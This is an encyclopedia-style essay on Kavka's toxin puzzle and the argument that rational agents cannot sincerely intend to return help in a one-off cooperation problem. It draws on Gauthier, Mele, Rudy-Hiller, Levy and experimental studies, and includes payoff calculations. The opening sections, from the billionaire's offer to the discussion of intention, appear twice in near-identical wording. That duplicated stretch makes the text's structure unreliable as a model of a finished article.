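# Kavka's toxin puzzle and the objection that rational agents cannot intend to cooperate

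## The toxin puzzle and the dilemmas it is compared with

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about whether a person can intend to do something that she knows she will have no reason to do when the time comes. Gregory Kavka set it out in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a four-page note in *Analysis*, where he imagined a large prize for having an intention, whether or not one acts on it. Philosophers of action usually expect the puzzle to reveal something about intention itself, but they disagree about exactly what constraints it reveals, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*.

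Other philosophers have applied the puzzle to cooperation. Two people can often do better by helping each other than by working alone, but the one who is helped first may have nothing to gain from helping in return. If a rational person cannot intend to drink the toxin, perhaps she cannot intend to return the help either, in which case she cannot honestly say that she will.

### The billionaire's offer

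An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day, but it would not threaten her life or have any lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in her bank account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink it. A brain scanner built by a "Doctor X" will detect whether she has the intention. She is a cognitive scientist and a former student of Doctor X, and she has no doubt that the scanner will read her correctly. Her spouse, a biochemist, confirms what the toxin does, and her daughter, a lawyer, checks the billionaire's documents.

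She signs, thinking this is an easy way to get rich, but then begins to worry. If at midnight she is still thinking of taking the money without drinking, she will not be intending to drink. So perhaps she will have to drink, and she would gladly put up with a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, and nothing she does with the vial can change that. She considers intending tonight to drink and changing her mind tomorrow. Kavka remarks that someone with that plan does not intend to drink, and at most intends to form that intention.

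Her son, a strategist for the Pentagon, suggests that she bind herself to drinking. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could sign a legal agreement that gives all her assets, including the million, to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink. She could even hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. Any of these would give her a separate and sufficient reason to drink tomorrow, and so would let her intend it tonight. Her daughter, who has read the contract, says it forbids them all. It also forbids her to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or to arrange to forget the main facts of her situation. A promise to herself might work if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but Kavka stipulates that she does not.

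She makes one more attempt, which recalls Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about choosing when a reliable predictor has foreseen the choice), by looking for evidence that earlier recipients won the million when and only when they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first person to receive the offer or, in an alternative that Kavka adds in brackets, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Towards midnight she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin. Kavka ends the story there, without saying whether she got the money.

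The puzzle doesn't allow Kavka's character to hire a hitman or sign a binding contract, which would change what she has reason to do tomorrow afternoon, or to use hypnosis or forgetting, which would interfere with her reasoning about it. She has to form an ordinary intention by ordinary deliberation, in full knowledge of her circumstances. We should therefore be careful about applying the puzzle to everyday life, where people who want others to trust them can rely on contracts, reputations and consciences. Someone with a reputation to lose has an added reason to follow through, as Kavka's character would if she had hired the hitman.

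David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) changes some details of the story. The money arrives at midnight, and the drinking is due at eight the next morning. More importantly, Gauthier replaces the scanner with a wealthy scholar, notorious for his shrewdness about other people's intentions, who pays if he *believes* that the recipient sincerely intends to drink. The recipient has little hope of outsmarting the scholar, but he could be mistaken, and a successful bluff would earn the million just as a sincere intention would. Kavka's character has no hope of winning the money by bluffing.

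### Intention and rational choice

The word "intention" can refer to the intention with which someone is acting, as when she opens a vial with the intention of smelling what is inside. It can also refer to an intention for the future, which a person can have while she is doing nothing about it. An article on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats intentions for the future as a separate problem, one that Donald Davidson's early theory of acting for a reason could not easily handle. Kavka's billionaire is paying for an intention for the future, by which I mean a settled commitment to do something later, which is more than a wish to do it.

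## The toxin puzzle and the dilemmas it is compared with

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about whether a person can intend to do something that she knows she will have no reason to do when the time comes. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a large prize that someone wins for having an intention, whether or not she acts on it. Philosophers of action usually expect the puzzle to reveal something about intention, but as Rudy-Hiller (2019) points out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, they disagree about which constraints on intending it reveals.

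Other philosophers have applied the puzzle to cooperation. Two people can often do better by helping each other than by working alone, but the one who is helped first may gain nothing by helping in return. If a rational person cannot intend to drink the toxin, perhaps she also cannot intend to return the help, and then she cannot honestly say that she will.

### The billionaire's offer

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but would not threaten her life or have any lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her one million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She does not have to drink it to get the money, which will be in her bank account by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind once she has it. A brain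 scanner designed by a "Doctor X" will detect whether she has the intention. As a cognitive scientist and former student of Doctor X, she has no doubt that the scanner will be accurate. Her spouse, a biochemist, confirms what the toxin does, and her daughter, a lawyer, checks the billionaire's documents.

She signs, thinking this is an easy way to get rich. Then she realizes that if at midnight she still plans to take the money and leave the vial alone, she will not intend to drink. So perhaps she will really have to drink, and she would gladly put up with a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking can't change that. She considers intending tonight to drink and changing her mind tomorrow. Kavka remarks that someone with that plan does not intend to drink, and at most intends to intend to drink.

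Her son, a strategist for the Pentagon, suggests that she commit herself in advance. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could sign a legal agreement that gives all her assets, including the million, to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink. Or she could hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. Any of these would give her a separate and sufficient reason to drink tomorrow, and so would let her intend it tonight. The daughter, who has read the contract, reports that it forbids them all. It also forbids her to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or to forget the main facts of her situation. A promise to herself might help if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but Kavka stipulates that she does not.

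She makes one more attempt, with Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about choosing when a reliable predictor is involved) in mind. She looks for evidence that earlier recipients won the million when and only when they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first person to receive the offer or, in Kavka's bracketed alternative, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Towards midnight she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin. Kavka ends the story without disclosing whether she got the money.

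The puzzle depends heavily on its exclusions. Hiring a hitman or signing a binding contract would change what Kavka's character has reason to do tomorrow afternoon, and hypnosis or forgetting would interfere with her reasoning about it. Without these options, she has to form an ordinary intention by ordinary deliberation, knowing her circumstances fully. This is a reason for care in applying the puzzle to everyday life, where people who want others to trust them can rely on contracts and reputations. Someone with a valuable reputation to lose is more like Kavka's character after she has hired the hitman.

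David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, changes some details of the story. The money arrives at midnight, and the recipient is to drink the toxin at eight the next morning. More importantly, he replaces the scanner with a wealthy scholar, notorious for his shrewdness about other people's intentions, who pays if he *believes* that the recipient sincerely intends to drink. The recipient has little hope of outsmarting the scholar, but the scholar can make mistakes, and a successful bluff would also earn the million. Kavka's character has no hope of bluffing, because she takes the scanner to be perfect.

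### Intention and rational choice

Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention for the future, which is a settled commitment to do something later and more than a wish to do it. A person can have such an intention before doing anything about it. An article on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intentions for the future from the intention with which someone is acting, as when she opens a vial with the intention of smelling what is inside. It adds that Donald Davidson's early account of the intention with which someone acts could not easily accommodate intentions for the future. Kavka also holds that intentions for the future are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act, and the puzzle depends on this claim.

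A person who intends to do something may still not do it. Gauthier notes that she may sincerely assure someone that she will do it and later change her mind with good reason, because she had misjudged the situation or because the situation or her priorities have changed. So it is not odd that the billionaire leaves his guest free to reconsider. The guest's difficulty is that she already knows tonight everything that will bear on her choice tomorrow.

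The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (the rationality of choosing means to one's ends). According to this theory, a rational agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, based on how much she values it. For each act available to her, she multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the outcome will come about if she performs that act, then adds up the products. She chooses the act with the highest total. An agent can follow the theory without being selfish. Gauthier's working example is an agent who aims for her own life to go as well as possible, but he says she could equally aim for the world, seen from her perspective, to go as well as possible.

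The toxin story gives an easy example. Let *r* be the reading accuracy, the probability that the scanner or the shrewd donor correctly detects whether she has the intention, and suppose for simplicity that *r* is the same whether she has it or not. She receives the million with probability *r* if she has the intention and 1 − *r* if she doesn't, so having it raises her expected winnings by (2*r* − 1) million dollars. This gain is zero if the donor is only guessing (*r* = 0.5), $800,000 at *r* = 0.9, and the full million with Kavka's perfect scanner. It is an autonomous benefit, meaning that it comes from having the intention, whether or not she carries it out. Drinking the toxin that afternoon would make her ill for a day and earn her no more money, whether or not she has already received the million.

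### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

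A standard set of payoffs for the game is 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first number is the utility of the player who chooses the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **She defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

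Expected utility gives the same result. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates, and assume that it does not depend on what she does (some decision theorists would drop this assumption for players who think alike). Cooperating has an expected utility of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected utility of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The difference is 1 + *p*, so defecting is always better by at least one point, and its advantage grows with her confidence that the other player will cooperate.

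The payoffs already include everything the players care about. If one player would feel so guilty about defecting against a cooperator that the outcome was worth only 2 to her, she would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, and they would be playing a different game.

### Simultaneous, sequential and repeated play

In *simultaneous play* each player chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. The two need not move at the same instant; the prisoners only have to leave their notes with the jailer before the prosecutor comes back. An intention to cooperate can benefit a player here only if the other player can detect it beforehand and responds to it. Gauthier has used "transparency" for the extreme case, in which a player's intentions are completely visible to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even then it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry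 out a visible intention if she would gain by ignoring it.

In *play in turn*, one player moves first and the other sees that move before making her own. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Gauthier adapted it in his harvest story, in which you help me bring in my crop and I then choose whether to help you with yours. With the payoffs above, if the first player cooperates, the second gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the first player defects, the second gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So the second player defects either way. The first player can work this out in advance. She expects 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she defects too, and moving in turn does not resolve the dilemma.

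But suppose the first player could count on the second to copy her move. Then she would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she would cooperate, and the second player would also get 3 instead of 1. The second player would therefore benefit from being someone who returns cooperation, provided that the first player can tell.

In *repeated play*, the same two players face the dilemma round after round, and each remembers what the other did in earlier rounds. Over ten rounds, constant cooperation earns each player 30 points and constant defection earns each 10. Taking turns exploiting each other is worse than steady cooperation, because a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The number of rounds may be fixed and known to both players, infinite, or indefinite. In the indefinite case, the game has a constant probability of continuing after each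 round. If that probability is 0.9, the players can expect ten rounds on average, but they never know that they are in the last one. Because defecting in one round can provoke the other player to defect later, a player may have an ordinary reason to cooperate now, based on the consequences of cooperating. Kavka's character has no reason of this kind to drink the toxin.

### From the toxin to cooperation

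Kavka does not discuss the prisoner's dilemma in *The Toxin Puzzle*. He describes a private offer to one person, made by a billionaire who does not care whether that person drinks the toxin. The earlier work of his own that he mentions is a 1978 paper on deterrence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an observation about repeated dilemmas to a different paper that Kavka published in 1983, on Hobbes's war of all against all.

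Gauthier tells the harvest story and the toxin story in the same article and applies one account of rational deliberation to both. Joseph Mintoff (1996) describes the toxin puzzle as a threat to Gauthier's argument that it is sometimes rational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. That argument relies on the claim that when it is rational to form an intention, it is sometimes rational to act on it. The puzzle seems to cast doubt on claims of this type, because forming the intention to drink the toxin may be rational, but drinking it does not seem to be. Mintoff wants to maintain that cooperating can be rational without having to defend pointless toxin drinking.

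Kavka's character and the second player in the harvest case rank their outcomes in the same way. Kavka's character would most like to have the money without drinking, then to have the money and drink, then to have neither the money nor the illness, and least of all to drink for nothing. The second player would most like to receive help without returning it (5), then to receive help and return it (3), then to have no help on either side (1), and least of all to give help and receive none (0). Each wants a benefit that depends on what they intend to do, but the benefit comes before the act, and by then acting only leaves them worse off. The cases differ in that the farmer who helps first, unlike the billionaire, cares whether the other will act, since his own harvest depends on it.

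The objection to cooperation, which may be called the toxin argument, concerns a second player who wants the first to help her. He will do so only if he expects her to help in return. Suppose that she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so she can give him this expectation only by really intending to help. Once he has helped her, however, she will get 3 by helping him and 5 by refusing. She will then have no sufficient reason to help, and she knows this now. If a rational agent cannot intend an act that she foresees having no sufficient reason to perform, then she cannot intend to return his help, and she cannot sincerely tell him that she will. (Gauthier states this last step clearly, as a consequence of a view about reasons that he goes on to reject.) The first player can follow the same reasoning, so he does not help, and both end up with 1. This goes further than the familiar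 complaint that rational players defect when they get the chance, because it implies that the second player cannot even intend to cooperate, although intending to and then doing it would leave her two points better off.

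## Why a rational person seems unable to intend to drink

Kavka tells a story and adds a short diagnosis, but he does not lay out a formal argument. Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lays one out for him in seven steps. Applied to Kavka's character, they are roughly these:

1. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have won the million or not, and nothing she does that afternoon can affect which.
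2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
3. She will also have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will make her ill.
4. She will recognize all of this tonight.
5. She cannot intend to do what she rightly believes to be fundamentally irrational, that is, something she has no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So she will not be able to form the intention tonight.
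7. So she will not be able to win the money.

Steps 1 and 3 come from the billionaire's terms. Step 4 holds because she is thinking clearly and the contract forbids her to forget. Step 2 is less secure than it looks, because although drinking will bring her no money, she might have a reason to drink that does not depend on its consequences. Gauthier claims that she does, and Levy disagrees. Even if she has such a reason, as Levy points out, the prospect of a day's pain could outweigh it, and then drinking would still be irrational. Step 5 is a general claim about what people can intend, and the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about her intention tonight.

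### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Kavka supports something close to step 5 with an account of intentions. He thinks that intentions rest on reasons for the act, meaning features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values, and drinking the toxin has no such features for his character. If an intention were instead an inner performance or a command she gave herself, she would only have to watch the clock and perform it or give the command at midnight.

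People cannot believe whatever they want to, because their evidence constrains them, and Kavka holds that reasons for action constrain intentions in the same way. Suppose the billionaire had offered the million for believing that the vial contains lemonade. The agent would have had an excellent reason to want this belief, but she could not have formed it just by deciding to, because the offer would not have been evidence about the vial.

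Kavka also argues that reasons to intend and reasons to act can differ. Usually they are the same, as when someone's reason for intending to see the dentist on Friday is her reason for seeing the dentist. In the toxin case, the million-dollar prize gives the agent a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Kavka observes that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two standards conflict. The agent must then either act irrationally, intend irrationally, or lose some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking.

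The comparison with belief may be too strict. Some philosophers, among them Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah, hold that a person can form an intention by deliberating only if she considers reasons for the act itself. Rudy-Hiller rejects this view and cites several counterexamples, including one from Randolph Clarke's *Autonomous Reasons for Intending* (2008). Someone who has to choose between two options for later may choose now so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with an important task. Her peace of mind is an autonomous benefit, like the million in the toxin case. So people seem able to form intentions partly for such benefits. But the person in Clarke's example presumably has some reason to take either option, and the benefit only explains why she chooses now. Kavka's character has no reason to drink at all, so this example doesn't refute step 5.

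### Impossible, irrational or very hard

"She can't intend to drink" might mean that the intention is impossible for her, that it would be irrational, or that she would find it very hard to form, and these claims need different premises. Kavka does not settle on one. He writes that you cannot form the intention "(or have extreme difficulty doing so)" without exotic tricks.

If the intention to drink is impossible, this must be because of what intentions are. Rudy-Hiller uses "metaphysical constraint" for a condition that an attitude must meet to count as an intention. He contrasts this with a rational constraint, which someone might violate through hypnosis or some other non-rational process. Kavka's story seems to require only that his character cannot reach the intention by deliberating, because the contract's ban on hypnotists would have little point if nobody could have the intention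 without a reason to drink.

Step 5 goes directly from her lack of reasons to drink to the conclusion that she cannot intend to. Gilbert Harman's chapter *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998) describes a longer route, through her prediction of her own behavior. If she can see that she will have no reason to drink tomorrow, she can see that she will not drink, and it will then be difficult for her to intend to. It is impossible, rather than just difficult, only if we assume that she foresees the choice she will face, that she believes she will be rational when she faces it, and that she cannot intend what she believes she will not do.

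The argument also relies on her belief in her own rationality. Suppose she knows that she is stubborn, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will drink simply because she has been telling herself all night that she will. She then believes that she probably won't drink, but she isn't sure. Alfred Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, mentions a proposal that nobody can intend to do what she believes she probably will not do, which would mean that she cannot intend to drink. His own explanation of the puzzle relies on a weaker claim, that nobody can intend to do what she is convinced she will not even try to do. That claim leaves it possible for her to intend to drink. But merely expecting that she might drink is not yet intending to, so her stubbornness would only remove an obstacle to the intention.

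Whether the intention to drink is irrational depends on how one judges intentions. Levy judges it by its expected results and finds it rational, because the million outweighs a day of pain even if the agent ends up drinking. The intention is irrational only if one judges it by the act intended. Even then, it would earn the money, since Doctor X's scanner detects intentions whether they are rational or not. So only someone who never forms irrational intentions would be unable to get the million.

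This matters for cooperation because the toxin argument is about what a *rational* agent can intend. Its defender could claim only that the intention is irrational and leave open whether less rational people can have it. The argument would then not apply to those people, who might go on making sincere promises and gaining from them. Levy warns that even if intending to drink is rational, it doesn't follow that it is possible. The toxin puzzle may itself be a case where it would be rational to have an intention that nobody in that position can form.

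A generalization about human psychology is enough to support the claim that the intention is very hard to form. That claim implies that few people would collect the million, but it does not support steps 6 and 7.

### The man who would drink it anyway

Mele looks for someone who can win the money while fully aware that he will have no reason to drink. He adds the condition that the billionaire pays only if the person is convinced at midnight that he will have no reason to drink the next day. This excludes people with a heroic commitment to carrying out their intentions, because the commitment would give them a reason.

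Mele's first case relies on forgetting, which the terms of the offer forbid. Fred arranges for the toxin to be in his afternoon tea and expects to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight he intends to drink the toxin unintentionally with his tea the next day. Fred doesn't get paid, but Mele takes the case to show that not every intention rests on reasons for the intended act. One might reply that Fred intends only to drink tea and predicts that he will swallow toxin with it. In any case, Fred does not intend to drink the toxin intentionally, and Mele recognizes that Kavka could still be right about the usual kind of intention, which is to do something intentionally.

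Mele's main character is Fred's brother, Ted. An evil genius will make Ted drink any non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him, unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. Ted is convinced that he cannot escape. He controls only whether he drinks intentionally or unintentionally, and he doesn't care which. He also never loses an intention unless he carries it out or deliberately abandons it. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that since he is going to drink the toxin anyway, he might as well intend to. He settles on drinking it at 12:01 the next afternoon, in his kitchen, stirred into a milk shake. He knows that he will have no reason to drink it, but he will also have no reason to abandon the intention, because abandoning it would not spare him the illness. So he expects to drink the toxin intentionally, and Mele concludes that he wins the million.

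Mele compares Ted to someone with two equally good options who picks one by tossing a coin. The toss gives her no reason to prefer either option, but it lets her settle on one. In the same way, the million lets Ted settle on drinking intentionally, even though it is not a reason to drink.

Mele argues that Ted can intend to drink even though he regards his drinking as inevitable, because he can still choose whether to drink intentionally. Rudy-Hiller offers a more realistic example. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, is stuck in a boring philosophy talk and can tell that within a minute she will start cursing unintentionally. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to make the talk stop. She therefore intends to do something that she believes she would have done anyway. But she has a reason for it, so her case supports only Mele's claim that people can intend what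 they regard as inevitable.

Another objection is that Ted's intention gives him a reason to drink, in which case he fails Mele's condition. Harman's chapter asks the same about the ordinary recipient, who may or may not have a reason to drink when the time comes. If she could give herself one by forming the intention, step 2 would be open to doubt. Mele doubts that intentions usually provide reasons. If someone asks why he turned on his computer and he replies "Because I intended to", he makes clear that it was no accident, but he does not give his reason, which was to show his daughter how the computer worked. He allows an exception for things a person intends for their own sake, such as doing what is right, but neither Ted nor Kavka's character values drinking toxin for its own sake.

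If Mele is right about Ted, step 5 is false as a universal claim, because an agent can intend, even rationally intend, to do something that he knows he will have no reason to do. But Mele limits this exception to agents who are convinced that they will perform the act whether they intend to or not. Kavka suggested to him the less fanciful example of a president who believes that after a large nuclear attack his country would retaliate whatever he ordered, and who can therefore intend retaliation for its deterrent effect. The second farmer in the harvest case is not in this position, because she knows that once her own corn is in, she can refuse to help and nobody will make her.

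Mele can still explain why most people would fail to win the money. People who are convinced they will have no reason to drink are normally also convinced they will not even try to, and this second conviction prevents them from intending to drink. On this explanation, the lack of a reason matters only because it leads people to expect that they will not try.

### What could explain her drinking

Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win but thinks Mele has not fully explained the puzzle. Rudy-Hiller asks why Kavka's character is so sure that she won't even try, and his answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. A normative reason justifies an act by showing that it is desirable or required from the point of view of, say, prudence or morality. A motivating reason is the motive that explains why someone acted. People who ask about the motive for a terrible crime want a motivating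 reason, and they do not expect it to justify the crime.

Rudy-Hiller proposes that a person cannot form an intention by deliberating if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motivating reason that could explain her doing the act intentionally. She does not need to have an explanation ready. He thinks Ted passes this test because, if someone asked Ted tomorrow why he was drinking the toxin, he could answer that he had formed the intention and had no reason to give it up. An ordinary recipient of the offer could not say this, because giving up the intention would spare her a day of illness. She would have no motive for drinking, and she knows this at midnight.

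He also thinks that ordinary life refutes a view he attributes to Kavka, that people cannot intend to do what they believe they will have no normative reason to do. Weak-willed people intend things they think they should not do, and some people pursue what they believe to be bad. The evidence from weakness of will is less decisive than he suggests. A smoker who intends to have a cigarette against her better judgment usually has some reason to smoke, since she will enjoy it, and Kavka's claim was about acts the agent has no reason to perform. But her case does count against a stronger claim, that nobody can intend an act she believes she lacks *sufficient* reason to perform. Because the toxin argument is about sufficient reason, its conclusion has to be about rational agents and can't rest on the nature of intention alone.

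Under Rudy-Hiller's principle, some people could still win the prize. He grants that ordinary people sometimes act out of "sheer willfulness", doing something merely because they intended to. Someone who expected to be willful tomorrow would have a motivating reason available, however foolish, so the principle would not rule out her intending to drink. It rules this out for Kavka's character because she expects to be sensible. Her confidence in her own rationality is therefore as important to Rudy-Hiller's explanation as it is to Mele's.

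### Ordinary judgments about intending

Kavka and his critics rely on their own sense of what counts as intending something, but several psychologists and philosophers have asked other people for their judgments. In *Toxic intentions* (2024), Buckwalter and Turri report three experiments based on the toxin puzzle and conclude that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason for the act. Participants judged that the person in the story voluntarily intended to do something, such as drink a toxic chemical, even though they denied that he had a good reason to do it.

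In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) tested a related constraint, that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States read one of five short stories, about a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowned swimmer, a heroin addict, a physicist working on a proof, or a man whose car would not start. Each story had a version in which the character believed success was possible and one in which the character believed it was impossible. In both versions, the character announced that he or she would succeed. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the character on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for "intends" was 6.32 when the character believed success was possible and 5.25 when the character believed it was impossible, both well above the midpoint of 4.

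The second experiment used only the story about the physicist, Sabrina. The researchers analyzed 290 responses after excluding 20 people who failed a comprehension check. Half of the participants chose between "does intend" and "does not intend", and the rest chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". With the second pair, most participants no longer said that Sabrina intended to do what she thought impossible. The third experiment, with 140 participants after exclusions, kept this pair and added a sentence to the story saying that Sabrina cancels all her other work and devotes all her time, attention and resources to the proof.

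| Participants who said that Sabrina intends to solve the proof | She believes it is impossible | She believes it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Does intend" or "does not intend" | 62 of 66 (94%) | 77 of 77 (100%) |
| "Actually does intend" or "is only telling herself" | 32 of 69 (46%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| The same answers, and she cancels her other work | 49 of 60 (82%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |

The drop to 46 percent suggests that some participants had been taking Sabrina at her word, and accepted another description of her state of mind when given one. The recovery to 82 percent suggests that they wanted evidence that she was really committed. Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of intention allows people to intend what they believe to be impossible. They add that participants may never have fully accepted that the task was impossible, and that the results do not show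 whether such intentions are rational or how often anyone can form them.

These results count against the claim that the meaning of "intend" rules out intending what one believes to be impossible, but they don't conflict with Mele's explanation of the puzzle. Sabrina believes that she will fail, but she is trying as hard as she can, and there is a large prize for the solution. Kavka's character could drink the toxin easily, but she has nothing to gain by drinking it and expects not to try. The results in *Toxic intentions* are closer to the case of Kavka's character, but they are also judgments about how to describe someone else. Kavka's billionaire pays according to what the scanner detects in her brain at midnight, and it might detect no intention even if most people would say that she had one.

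Results also depend on whether researchers ask if someone has an intention or if she could reason her way into it. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) ran six studies on what people think others can bring themselves to believe, desire, intend and do. They argue that people think a person can start reasoning at will but cannot overrule it. On this folk view, someone who thinks a matter through ends up with whatever attitude her reasons support, and it is difficult or impossible for her to reason her way to an irrational one. This agrees fairly well with Kavka's view. For beliefs and desires, people made an exception for someone who could forget or suppress what she knew, a trick that the billionaire's contract forbids.

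## How the argument carries over to a single promise of help

### Two farmers and a move to Florida

Hume's farmers appear in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from harvesting each field together, but neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows this. The farmer with the later crop expects that if he helped today, he would get no help tomorrow. So he leaves his neighbour to work alone, the neighbour does the same to him, and both lose their harvests.

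Hume thought that people usually solve this problem because they will need each other again. Someone who has received help returns it because she hopes to receive more and can foresee the consequences of refusing. Gauthier removes both reasons. In his version, the farmer whose corn ripens first is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again. She will not need her neighbour's help next year, and it won't matter to her if the whole district shuns her. She is also indifferent to the neighbour himself. Once he has helped her, helping him would only make her worse off, although exchanging help would still leave her better off than if they had both harvested alone.

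Since her neighbour would see through a lie, she can get his help only by sincerely assuring him that she will return it. An assurance, in Gauthier's sense, is more than a mention of an intention but lacks the moral force of a promise. She could return the help, since she would only have to walk over to his field and start work. But to give the assurance sincerely, she must intend to return the help and believe that she will. If she thinks that she is rational and that returning the help would be irrational, she will not believe that she will do it. Gauthier points out that an act's irrationality can therefore make an earlier act impossible, in this case giving the sincere assurance, even though the irrational act itself is still possible.

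### The scan, the payment and the drinking

The neighbour's judgment of her sincerity corresponds to the billionaire's brain scan, his work on her field to the million dollars, and her later work on his field to drinking the toxin. In both stories the unwelcome act comes too late to affect the benefit.

The farmer's intention is conditional, however, because she means to help her neighbour only if he helps her. Kavka had discussed conditional intentions in his earlier paper on deterrence, and he presented the toxin puzzle as extending some of that paper's conclusions to unconditional intentions. The condition affects how much she can lose by having the intention. Someone who intends to drink the toxin intends to drink it even if the scanner makes a mistake and she isn't paid, whereas the farmer has no help to return if her neighbour stays at home.

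### When the intention would pay

The following illustrative calculation is not Gauthier's. It uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *r* is again the reading accuracy. Suppose the neighbour helps only when he detects an intention to return the help, and is equally accurate whether or not she has that intention.

If she intends to return his help and would do so, he detects the intention with probability *r*, and they help each other, which gives her 3. Otherwise he stays at home and she gets 1. Her expected payoff is 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. If she doesn't have the intention, he correctly stays at home with probability *r*, which gives her 1. With probability 1 − *r* he helps by mistake, and she gets 5 by not helping him in return. Her expected payoff is *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Intending to return the help is better when 1 + 2*r* is greater than 5 − 4*r*, that is, when *r* is greater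 than 2/3.

| Reading accuracy | She intends to return help and does | She never intends to | She intends to but then refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If her neighbour were only guessing, she would do better without the intention, because he would help her half the time anyway. At an accuracy of 0.9, the intention doubles her expected payoff even though she has to carry it out. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can detect each other's intentions this accurately.

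Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, makes a similar calculation for Kavka's story, with a lie detector that can make mistakes. In his example, the prize is worth 1,000,000 and the illness is a loss of 100,000. The detector accepts 90 percent of true statements and catches 80 percent of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect 800,000 after subtracting the loss from the illness, while someone who falsely claims that she intends to drink can expect 200,000. Intending to drink is clearly better, but Wapner concludes that a rational person can't do it, because she knows that she will have no reason to drink when the day comes. He advises her to lie and hope that the detector fails.

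### Why she cannot plan to refuse

The last column of the table gives the highest payoffs at every accuracy above one half. A farmer who sincerely intended to return the help, but refused once her own corn was harvested, would get 5 if her neighbour had read her correctly and 1 if he had not. Her expected payoff would be 1 + 4*r*, or 4.6 at an accuracy of 0.9.

Gauthier accepts that someone can give a sincere assurance and later fail to honour it, but he denies that she can choose to do both. If she is already planning to refuse when she speaks to her neighbour, she does not intend to help him and her assurance is insincere. That puts her in the middle column, where she can expect 1.4. Kavka's character faces the same difficulty when she considers intending tonight to drink the toxin and then changing her mind tomorrow. A farmer who changes her mind might end up with 4.6, but she cannot plan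 to get it that way.

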